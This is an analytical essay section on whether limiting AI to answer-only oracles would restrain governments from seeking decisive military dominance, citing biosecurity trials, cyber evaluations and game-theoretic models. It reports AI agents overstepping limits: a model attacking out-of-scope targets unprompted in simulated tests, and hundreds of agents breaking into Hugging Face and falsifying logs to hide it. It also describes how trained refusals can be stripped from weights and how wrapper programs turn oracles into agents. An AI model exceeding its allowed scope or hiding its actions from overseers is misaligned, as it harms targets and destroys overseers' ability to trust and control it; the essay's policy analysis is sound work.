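A trial in a biology laboratory gives some idea of that gap. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

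Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for a harder task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

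So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A government would also give an oracle's answers to experienced biologists, who already have basic laboratory skills and can often recognise bad advice. The trial is therefore better evidence about amateurs than about governments, and it tested models that are now more than a year old.

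Help with analysis may be much more valuable than help with lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the trial with a later study in which novices did biology tasks entirely on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. An answer-only system helps most with tasks like these, where the answer is the finished product.

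### Planning and production

An oracle could write an entire war plan, with alternatives for whatever might go wrong. People would have to choose a plan, carry it out and tell the oracle when events departed from it, whereas an agent could notice the change and revise the plan itself. But in a programme that lasts years, the extra conversations with an oracle would hardly matter.

An oracle's owner would have the most left to do in production. Blueprints for 10,000 underwater drones are of little use without factories, materials and workers. The oracle could explain how to lay out the factory and why a machine keeps breaking down, which might save a great deal of money, but somebody would still have to repair the machine. An agent that controlled enough robots could run the factory itself.

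Laboratory automation is a small example of the difference. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. It also reports an experiment in which one model wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and successfully ran it on a liquid-handling robot. This was one procedure in a laboratory that people had already built and equipped, which is far from an automated weapons industry. But the robot did the kind of bench work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at, and an oracle could have written the protocol but not run it.

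### Cyber operations and command

An answer-only system could do more of the work of a cyberattack than of building a drone, because computer code is text. It could find a flaw in a rival's software and write the program that exploits it. A person would then have to run the program, describe what happened and ask what to do next. An agent could continue through the network by itself, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

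The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in September 2026 on simulated attacks by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers hadn't asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

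The agent therefore did the work and also took initiative that nobody wanted. With an oracle, a person would at least have had to decide to run the code. But these were simulations, which can't show how the model would perform against a military network with alert defenders. The reported comparison also didn't include a team of people helped by an oracle, so it doesn't measure how much work the agent would save a skilled attacker.

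The main disadvantage of using an oracle to command forces is delay. Suppose an attacker has found 200 missile launchers, and an officer needs 30 seconds to put each sighting to the oracle and pass on its recommendation. One officer would take 100 minutes, which could give the rival time to launch everything. Twenty officers working in parallel would take five minutes. A large staff can therefore make up for some of the delay, if the work can be divided evenly and nobody makes mistakes. An agent in direct control of the weapons could respond to all 200 sightings at once, with no officer or crew to refuse the order.

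The table compares these designs, assuming that each system is very capable within its limits and that the limits hold. The tool is a program that analyses sonar recordings, the system with a subject limit is an agent barred from military topics, and the system with a task limit is a drone that can only patrol one strait.

| Design | Research | Planning | Production | Cyber operations | Command of forces |
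|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that may answer anything | Supplies theories, designs and test plans; people do the experiments | Supplies full plans; people carry them out and report back | Supplies blueprints and advice; people build | Finds flaws and writes attack code; people run it | Recommends orders; people give and obey them |
| Tool AI | Flags unusual recordings; people do the rest | Supplies evidence for people's plans | None | None | Alerts people to possible contacts |
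| Agent barred from military subjects | Does civilian science, some of it useful for weapons | Plans civilian projects | Runs factories that make ordinary goods and parts | Writes and maintains ordinary software | None |
| System limited to one task | Collects data in the strait | Plans its own patrols | None | None | Patrols and reports; people decide what to do |
| Unrestricted agent | Runs the whole research programme where laboratories are automated | Makes plans and revises them | Orders materials and runs automated factories | Breaks into networks and moves through them | Directs automated forces |

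### Labour and knowledge

An owner loses labour and speed if an AI system is limited in the actions it can take, and knowledge if it is limited in the subjects it can discuss. How much either limit weakens a bid for dominance depends on which of these the owner lacks.

A weapons project can take much longer with an answer-only system than with an agent. Suppose a new weapon would normally take 100 months, with 60 for research and design and 40 for building and testing. An answer-only system that made research and design 100 times faster would cut that part to about two and a half weeks, but people would still build and test at their usual pace, so the project would take almost 41 months. An agent that also made building and testing five times faster would finish in less than nine months. An owner with a one-year lead could therefore complete the weapon before its rivals caught up if it had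 the agent, but not if it had only the answer-only system.

These numbers are invented, and the balance between thinking and building varies by project. For an attack on a computer network, nearly all the work might be analysis, so an oracle would provide most of the benefit. For a shield of orbiting interceptors, manufacturing and rocket launches would be most of the work.

In 1948 the United States knew how to make atomic bombs but had too few bombs and too few aircraft to carry them. An oracle might have suggested better ways to make both, but the most urgent need was for more workers and factories. By contrast, a navy that can't find its rival's submarines may have hundreds of ships but not know what to look for, so one good answer could help it more than a thousand obedient robots.

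An agent barred from military subjects could still help an owner that already had military knowledge. It could run steelworks, write logistics software and earn money, while human engineers used existing designs to turn the steel into missiles. This help would do more for the economic route to dominance than for a disarming strike, which probably depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

An oracle only answers questions, so it can't run a factory, but if it may answer on any subject, its owner can still obtain the science behind a new weapon. The owner is in a much weaker position if the oracle may discuss only pure mathematics, because it then can't explain how a warhead works, although its theorems might help to break a code.

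### The power of an oracle's owner

Early writing on oracles was mostly about how to stop the system from harming people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found serious problems even with such a narrow design. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future, and it would keep some of that power even if it could only talk.

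In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated misuse by the owner as a separate problem that would exist even if the oracle worked perfectly. An oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and the operator might have no right to that power or might not use it for the common good. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, also lists limited protection against foolish use by the operator as a weakness of oracles. For example, an oracle could answer a badly chosen question honestly and still lead its owner into a war.

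As a safeguard, an oracle could withhold any answer that it predicts would have disastrous consequences. This might protect a careless owner but would do much less to restrain a determined one, because somebody has to tell the system what counts as a disaster. A government that wants to dominate its rivals wouldn't count its own victory as one.

Bostrom's chapter also describes how an owner could use an oracle they don't trust. The owner can ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, or ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers. These precautions protect the owner from deception, but they make the oracle more useful for a bid for power. For example, a navy could test a new detector on its own submarines and discard it if it failed.

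Some answers are hard to check. A computer can check a formal proof, and engineers can test a sensor, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. If the oracle predicts that a rival's leader will back down, the owner will find out whether it was right only after making the threat. An oracle would therefore be more dependable for developing technology than for the political judgement that dominance requires.

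### Yes-or-no answers

An owner restricted to yes-or-no answers would make slower progress but could still get very detailed information. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and a design that fills a one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits. The owner could ask whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on. At one answer a second, the whole file would take about 93 days.

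The questions must all refer to the same design, or the oracle might describe one design in its first answer and another in its second. The owner could do this by asking about the shortest file that meets an exact list of requirements, provided the oracle could work out which file that was.

Errors are a bigger problem. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the finished file contains about 8,000 mistakes. The owner could ask every question five times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would probably remove all of them, but the job would take 463 days. But an oracle may make the same mistake each time it gets the same question, and repetition would not correct those mistakes. The owner would have to find any that remained by building the device and testing it.

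The owner would rarely need a complete design file. A navy that already makes sonar equipment might lack only the right material for one component. If that material is one of a million candidates, twenty yes-or-no answers can identify it. The restriction is therefore weakest against a government with good engineers, who can fill in everything else.

Limiting the number of answers would work better than limiting their length. With 100 copies of the oracle, the owner could get the full megabyte in about 22 hours. If an inspector had to approve every question and spent a minute on each, getting it would take 15 years. But this protection depends on the inspector, and a government that owned the oracle might be able to dismiss the inspector or hire more.

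### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, and his colleagues have proposed a more elaborate kind of oracle, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They think a system needs intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world to be a dangerous agent. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

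The system's world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Each extra bit needed to state a theory would halve its starting weight. To answer a question, the inference machine would average the predictions of all the theories according to their weights, so its answers would reflect uncertainty when several explanations were plausible.

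Suppose satellite radar shows a faint pattern on the sea, and two theories, an ocean current and a submarine's wake, explain it equally well. If the wake theory takes three more bits to state, it starts with an eighth of the ocean-current theory's weight, which gives it a probability of 11 per cent.

The system could then suggest the experiment likely to reduce its uncertainty most, such as sending a friendly submarine through the area. People would carry out each experiment and add its result to the data. If the pattern appears, and it was nine times as likely under the wake theory as under the current theory, the probability of the wake theory rises to 53 per cent. A second such result raises it to 91 per cent.

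Bengio and colleagues want to use this method to speed up medicine and other useful science, but it would work just as well for a navy. They acknowledge this danger and note that a user might ask for help with, for example, biological weapons, explosives or propaganda.

Most of the safety features concern the system's behaviour. It would start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one question to the next. It could also answer as if nobody would act on the answer, which would remove any reason to choose a prediction for its effect on the reader. These features might prevent the system from manipulating its owner, but the owner could still use a truthful answer to attack someone else.

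To deal with misuse, a second copy of the system would estimate the chance that an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if that chance exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures like this can't be enough without laws and treaties. If the owner is the government that writes the laws, it could raise the threshold or decide that harm to an enemy doesn't count.

Scientist AI would therefore still give its owner most of an oracle's benefits in research and planning. Production, cyber operations and command would still need people or other machines. Scientist AI could help with these too, since Bengio and colleagues want it to review the actions of ordinary agents and block dangerous ones. A military could use it to make its own agents less likely to hit the wrong target.

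The full design may be hard to build. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it, researchers had used the underlying methods only for short theories in specialised fields, and nobody had shown that the methods would work at the scale of the most capable models. In the short term, the group planned to adapt existing language models to do the checking, which would offer weaker guarantees.

### Aguirre's tool AI

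Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, would allow a much wider range of systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he classifies AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants to prevent anyone from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls the controllable systems that remain "Tool AI", which includes oracles, some narrow systems that act by themselves, and supervised programs like the sonar tool in the table.

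People would make the important decisions in any work these systems did. If a system could act by itself, its developer would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that figure. Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide that justification, for example by showing that a person can always switch a program off. For now, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. He would also combine several limited systems with ordinary software, so that together they could do complicated work while people could still follow each part.

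Armed forces could still use much of what this plan allows. Aguirre argues that governments should make AI tools "a true source of defense as well as national power". He suggests replacing the race to AGI with a national programme to build secure chips, write software that attackers can't break into and speed up science. Secure software would make it harder for any country to disable a rival's command links. Better science could help either side, depending on what scientists discovered.

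He also considers that governments may build AI into weapons and command systems. He insists that this AI would have to be secure and trustworthy, which he says current AI is not. A fleet of drones with narrow AI and proven limits might satisfy him. If those limits allowed the drones to follow and sink submarines, the fleet would still be a powerful weapon that its owner could rely on to follow orders.

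Aguirre recognises that a system can be dangerous because of the knowledge it contains. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find and pay a team of chemists, and persuade them to do something illegal and plainly wrong. A capable tool could provide the same expertise and follow every instruction. He would therefore restrict which systems developers could release to the public. That could stop a criminal, but it would make little difference to a government that owned the system and already employed chemists.

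He also suggests regulators should treat an expert AI system for virology as especially risky, even if it is narrow and passive. This is a sensible exception, because the answers of a system that can't act may still help someone make a virus more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to an expert system for detecting submarines, though a government would probably be reluctant to regulate its own system.

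Aguirre's plan would restrict a government most by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train and run AI. The cap would limit how much a system could work out, whatever form its answers took. An oracle under the cap might improve a navy's sonar but would be much less likely to make the series of discoveries needed to disarm a nuclear power. A superintelligent oracle built without such a cap would give its owner plenty of ideas, though the owner would still be short of labour and speed.

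## Does a limited system make dominance more or less attractive?

The developer in this section is a government, or a company acting with its government's support. An oracle gives the developer less labour and speed than an agent would, which makes a bid for decisive military advantage less likely to succeed and so less attractive. But an oracle may also be safer to own, which makes winning more appealing, and rivals can still build agents. The developer could therefore be more or less tempted to seek dominance, depending on which effect is larger.

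### A comparison of risks

Suppose the developer cares only about preventing a catastrophe, such as human extinction, a nuclear war or a permanent tyranny. It thinks a catastrophe will happen with probability *r* if it does not bid for dominance. A bid would succeed with probability *s*. A catastrophe could still follow a successful bid, with probability *g*, because the developer might lose control of its AI or become a tyrant itself. One could also follow a failed bid, with probability *f*, because frightened rivals might go to war.

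The chance of catastrophe from a bid is *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *f*, and the developer bids if this is lower than *r*. If failure is more dangerous than success, the developer therefore bids whenever *s* is higher than the break-even chance of success, (*f* − *r*)/(*f* − *g*).

If *r* is lower than *g*, the developer should never bid, because even a certain victory would make catastrophe more likely. If *r* is higher than *f*, the developer should bid even with no chance of winning, because failing would be less dangerous than waiting.

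The table gives five illustrative cases, with *f* at 50 per cent in each. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

| Case | Risk without a bid (*r*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Risk after success (*g*) | Overall risk from a bid | Break-even *s* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | 30% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 67% | Refrains |
| Oracle | 30% | 20% | 10% | 42% | 50% | Refrains |
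| Safer agent, equally strong | 30% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 44% | Bids |
| Oracle, with every rival under the same limit | 10% | 20% | 10% | 42% | 100% | Refrains |
| Oracle, while rivals race ahead | 45% | 20% | 10% | 42% | 12.5% | Bids |

The oracle's weakness makes a bid for dominance less attractive. Bidding is 5 percentage points more dangerous than waiting with an unrestricted agent, and 12 points more dangerous with the oracle. The oracle's safety, by itself, makes a bid more attractive. If the oracle gave its owner the agent's 50 per cent chance of success but kept its own lower risk after a victory, a bid would carry a 30 per cent risk, the same as waiting.

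A restriction deters a bid for dominance only if it removes something the bid needs. Requiring an AI agent to ask permission before any irreversible action might make the agent much less likely to escape control, but a government that wanted to attack would give permission.

### Why a safer system can be more tempting

In the table, the developer refrains when its agent is dangerous but bids for dominance when its agent is equally powerful and safer. A navy that expects its AI to ignore orders halfway through a submarine hunt has a strong reason not to use it for a first strike, but that reason disappears if the navy comes to trust the AI completely.

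Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a more general version of this argument. They argue that people can't use an AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably does what they want, so misuse on that scale requires alignment to have largely succeeded. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they don't recommend leaving AI misaligned, because a misaligned AGI might seize power itself. In their view, some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid adding to the risk of misuse, but good governance would still be essential.

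*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If neither state is using the riskiest technologies yet, making those technologies safer may reduce the overall danger less than expected, or even increase it, because the states become more willing to use them. Economists use the term risk compensation for a similar effect, in which people behave more dangerously once something becomes safer.

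*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result for companies, from a model by Fudenberg and Koh. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but they don't race if it is high.

These mathematical models show what follows from certain incentives, but they don't measure how strong those incentives are in real life. The table also gives a reason for doubt, because a developer that estimated every probability correctly and cared only about catastrophe would reduce the risk from 30 per cent to 27.5 per cent by bidding with the safer agent.

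The danger comes from developers that estimate badly or care about different outcomes than outsiders do. If the true risk after a failed bid were 70 per cent, not 50, the bid would raise the overall risk to 37.5 per cent. A developer might also put the risk after success at 5 per cent because it counts only loss of control. Outsiders who also worry about tyranny might put that risk at 30 per cent, and would then judge the same bid to carry a 40 per cent risk overall.

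The effect of safety research also depends on who benefits from it. A developer that keeps its methods secret makes its own bid for dominance safer but leaves its rivals' AI as dangerous as before. If it shares the methods and this cuts the risk of waiting from 30 per cent to 25 per cent, the developer with the safer agent again refrains from bidding. The temptation to bid is therefore a reason to share safety methods widely rather than to stop developing them.

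### When only one developer accepts a limit

An oracle's owner refrains from bidding for dominance when waiting carries a 30 per cent risk, but bids when rivals race ahead and the risk of waiting rises to 45 per cent. In both cases, the bid has a 20 per cent chance of success and an overall risk of 42 per cent.

The pressure would probably be strongest early on, because rivals that pull ahead also become harder to defeat. In this example, the owner would rather wait once its chance of success falls below 12.5 per cent. If that chance starts at 20 per cent and drops by two points a month, the owner has about four months in which a bid looks better than waiting. Such a deadline could push a government to act before it has checked its estimates.

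Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. For players who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending each round.

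Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. The effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a government that bid for dominance would risk everyone's lives.

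In the planned tests, players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent. If leaders also pay more attention to a rival's lead than to the size of the danger, they might bid for dominance even when, by their own estimates, they should wait.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a state that is behind cuts corners if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. If it is only moderately hostile, or far behind, it waits. By this reasoning, a limit that left a developer slightly behind a bitter enemy would tempt it to cut corners more than a limit that left it hopelessly behind, though few governments would deliberately accept being that far behind.

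However, a pause by one side doesn't always lead to desperation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which a state may consider far worse than losing. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are almost level and fear losing more, both race. In between, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

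In the fourth possible outcome, the leader pauses while its rival races, because the leader fears catastrophe and thinks it will probably win anyway. But the states in this model can't attack each other, so the model can't show what the leader would do if its rival were about to overtake it.

The 15 per cent figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues draw on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more. Those surveys didn't measure the risk of a particular race between two states. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and one of its authors, Anthony Aguirre, runs an institute that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

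One developer's limit might even reduce the risk of waiting. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economist Wioletta Dziuda and her colleagues built a model in which each additional competitor leads every firm to shift resources from safety to speed. If the effect also works in reverse, a developer that left the race would make the others a little more careful.

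A less threatening developer might also give its rivals less reason to attack, which is the aim of the restraint that Patell and Guest discuss. If either effect made waiting less risky, the oracle's owner would have even more reason to refrain. Case five assumes instead that rivals speed up, which is more likely if they see the limit as their chance to win.

### Could everyone stop at oracles?

A limit works best if every developer accepts it. In the table, this lowers the risk of waiting to 10 per cent, the same as the risk after a successful bid, so a developer would gain nothing from a bid even if it were certain to succeed. Getting every developer to accept the limit is hard because agents can do more than oracles and do it faster. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argued that these advantages would always give developers an economic reason to build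 agents.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research*, thought this argument was backwards. He argued that any safe AI will be less powerful than some more dangerous alternative, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because they could provide most of what people want from AGI, including new technology and clearer thinking about difficult decisions.

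Byrnes also thought an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep. If companies already had agents that asked permission before acting, a rogue employee might only have to remove that restriction. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, though he admitted that the barrier might not be very high.

Byrnes proposed a rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". This would also be clearer than an agreement to build only "low-impact" agents, which would lead to endless arguments about how much impact was too much. Outside auditors would have at least some chance of checking whether developers followed Byrnes's rule.

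Byrnes offered all this with low confidence, and he assumed that researchers would already know how to build oracles that were honest and didn't manipulate people. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and didn't reflect his current thinking, but the argument is still worth considering.

He wrote that if an oracle wasn't powerful enough, its owner could ask it how to build a better oracle, or even a safe agent. This makes oracles more useful, but it undermines his point about the barrier between oracles and agents, because any country that had signed the agreement could ask the same question.

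The country might not need a new design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps for military purposes, by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding it the results of each action. If a program did this automatically, the program and Scientist AI would together form an agent, even though Scientist AI still only answered questions.

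A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a related problem, using the example of a robot that points out enemy snipers. As soldiers come to trust the robot, they soon follow its orders in practice, and giving it a gun only removes a formality. Similarly, an army could obey the rule about pixels while its officers approved every recommendation from an oracle without thinking. The oracle would then be almost as useful as an agent in a bid for dominance.

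A more basic objection is that an oracle doesn't prevent anyone else from building an agent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist, and that access to an oracle is potentially a powerful resource. A government that announced a superintelligent oracle might therefore encourage its rivals to build something similar or less restricted. It could stop them only by agreement or by force. If it thought agreement was impossible, the pivotal act argument would apply again, but the government would have a weaker system to carry out the act.

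Recent papers disagree about whether oracles could compete with agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI might not need to be an agent to outperform people. But it predicts that economic pressure will reduce human oversight, and that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous. It also questions the distinction between oracles and agents, arguing that an oracle that keeps interacting with the same world is an agent whose actions are text.

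*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that only the part of a system that makes predictions has to be free of goals. The software around it could still search databases or run calculations under audited rules, as long as this made the current answer more accurate and didn't train the predictor to influence the world.

This could plausibly make oracles more competitive, but it would also make them less of a deterrent to seeking dominance. In the table, the oracle's owner refrains because its chance of success is only 20 per cent. If better tools raised that chance above 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the owner would bid for dominance. People who defend oracles as nearly as good as agents therefore can't also rely on the oracle's weakness to restrain its owner, and need the limit to apply to everyone.

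If it did, winning the race might also matter less. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that under most assumptions a race is as dangerous or more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A shared limit that kept a small lead from becoming decisive would give everyone less reason to neglect safety. This supports the table's assumption that a universal limit lowers the risk of waiting, but not the specific fall from 30 to 10 per cent.

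Some campaigners now want governments to agree on how fast AI is developed rather than on limiting it to oracles. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would give governments more time, but each side could still build agents, so a side that gained a decisive lead despite the deal could use a much stronger system than an oracle.

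### Where the comparison can mislead

Each developer has to make its own estimate of the risk of waiting, and much of that estimate depends on how it judges its rivals. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI developers are prone to motivated reasoning, which lets them see themselves as good and believe whatever suits their interests. A company that wants to win can easily persuade itself that its rivals are reckless.

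A small mistake is enough to change some of the decisions. The owner of the unrestricted agent would bid if it overestimated the risk of waiting by slightly more than 5 percentage points. The oracle's owner would bid only if it overestimated that risk by more than 12 points, or more than 32 if its rivals had accepted the same limit. Limits therefore give some protection against self-serving estimates. But if several developers make their own estimates, the most alarmed may act first, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

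Few governments care only about avoiding catastrophe, but a weaker system can deter an ambitious developer as well as a cautious one. Suppose a developer would accept an extra 20 percentage points of risk of catastrophe in return for certain victory. It would then accept 10 points for a 50 per cent chance of victory. A bid with the unrestricted agent adds only 5 points, so the developer bids. With the oracle, it would accept only 4 points for a 20 per cent chance of victory, but a bid adds 12, so it refrains. It would bid with the oracle only if it would accept more than 60 extra points of risk for certain victory.

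Other people would refuse to bid whatever the odds. They might think it wrong to threaten millions of people, even to prevent something worse, or believe that nobody has the right to rule the world. Their refusal matters more with an oracle, because people have to carry out its advice. If a bid depends on ten people who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing halfway through, all ten will cooperate only 35 per cent of the time. That would cut a 20 per cent chance of success to 7 per cent, and the oracle's owner would no longer bid even while its rivals raced ahead. In practice, though, the developer would try to choose people who were unlikely to refuse.

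There is also a practical argument for refusing on principle. A developer that knows its estimates are biased could decide to bid only if doing so appeared to reduce the risk by at least 20 points. Neither bid in the table would meet that threshold, since the safer agent reduces the risk by 2.5 points and the oracle in a race by 3. No one could estimate the chance of a world war precisely enough to rely on differences that small.

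The comparison also leaves out the option of using the AI to persuade governments instead of defeating them. Suppose the oracle's owner is in a race with a 45 per cent risk, and persuading every major government to accept the same limit would cut this to 10 per cent. Persuasion is then better than a bid if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance of working. If a failed attempt wasted time and raised the risk to 50 per cent, persuasion would need a 20 per cent chance. Someone as pessimistic about governments as John Wentworth might doubt that the chance is that high, but the developer should at least estimate it before deciding it has to bid.

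An oracle could help most by providing evidence that officials can check without trusting its owner, such as a reliable way to detect hidden data centres. It could also tell its owner exactly what to say to each leader, even if what it suggested was false. A developer that used it this way would be making a political bid for dominance, and other governments would have good reason to treat it as one.

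## Would the limit last, and would rivals believe in it?

If every developer limited its systems to oracles, each would have less reason to seek dominance, but only while the limits lasted and rivals believed in them. The developer in this section is a government that owns a very capable oracle. Its rivals know that it may accept the limit sincerely and still lift it in a crisis a few years later.

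### Pressure to let the oracle act

Developers have an economic reason to build agents, as Gwern argued. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and say the largest data-centre companies were spending several times that in 2025. Neither figure separates agents from other AI, but investors who have spent this much want systems that do paid work, and the leading companies already sell agents.

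They do so despite serious failures. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Armed forces want AI agents because waiting for human approval slows them down in battle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that militaries want the same hazardous abilities, such as hacking and autonomous operation, that a voluntary pause would rule out. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude supports this claim. Patell and Guest mention an American defence bill for 2026 that creates a committee on advanced AI. The committee would write safeguards, but as part of a strategy for adopting AGI.

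As with Bengio's Scientist AI, a short program could turn an oracle into an agent without retraining. If a navy's officers already type the oracle's recommendations into a drone controller, the navy could install such a program the first time the officers are too slow.

A limit on subject matter may be no harder to lift if it depends on refusals that the developer trained into the model. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. Refusals therefore restrain the developer much less than they restrain customers, who use the model through the developer's service.

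If a government has a 10 per cent chance of lifting its limit each year, the limit has a 73 per cent chance of lasting three years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. A rival that expects to catch up in three years might accept those odds, but one that expects to stay behind probably wouldn't.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They see two obstacles.

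The "power shift problem" is that a government's conduct while other countries can punish it is poor evidence of what it would do once they can't. Penalties also deter less as the prize grows. Losing $100 billion would hurt today, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, it would hurt about as much as losing $10 billion does now.

The other problem is type shift, meaning that intentions may change before anyone can act on them. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or stay in office and come to enjoy the thought of winning. No official has ever held this much power, so a rival can't infer much from even a long record of moderation. Appointing people who have consistently respected other countries' sovereignty would help a little.

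### Four ways to pay for credibility

Promises are easy to make, so governments often try to prove their intentions by giving something up. Patell and Guest take four kinds of such "costly signals" from international relations research and ask whether each would work when a decisive strategic advantage is at stake.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive government? |
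|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow that voters would enforce | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain from dominance |

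The troops and the base are standard examples of how a country shows it is willing to fight. A sunk cost can show this, but Patell and Guest prove that in their model it can't distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one.

Suppose a rival will attack unless it receives a convincing signal, and the government would lose 10 points in the war. A restrained government gains nothing from dominance, so it will sacrifice up to 10 points to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive government also expects to gain 50 points from dominance later, so it will sacrifice up to 60. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government from sending the signal would therefore deter the restrained one too. The same is true of sacrifices made in instalments, since the government makes them however it behaves.

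This weakens a test of sincerity that works fairly well for AI companies today. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits was good evidence of sincerity because few insincere companies would risk billions of dollars in revenue to keep up appearances. Many more would take that risk if the reward were control of the world.

Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes the government only if it breaks its promise. With the same numbers, a penalty of at least 50 points would make even the aggressive government keep it. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but this would matter less because either kind would keep its promise.

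It is hard to see who would impose such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other countries normally punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate in future, which matters much less to a government that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think a country would still have some reason to keep its promise, because it might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

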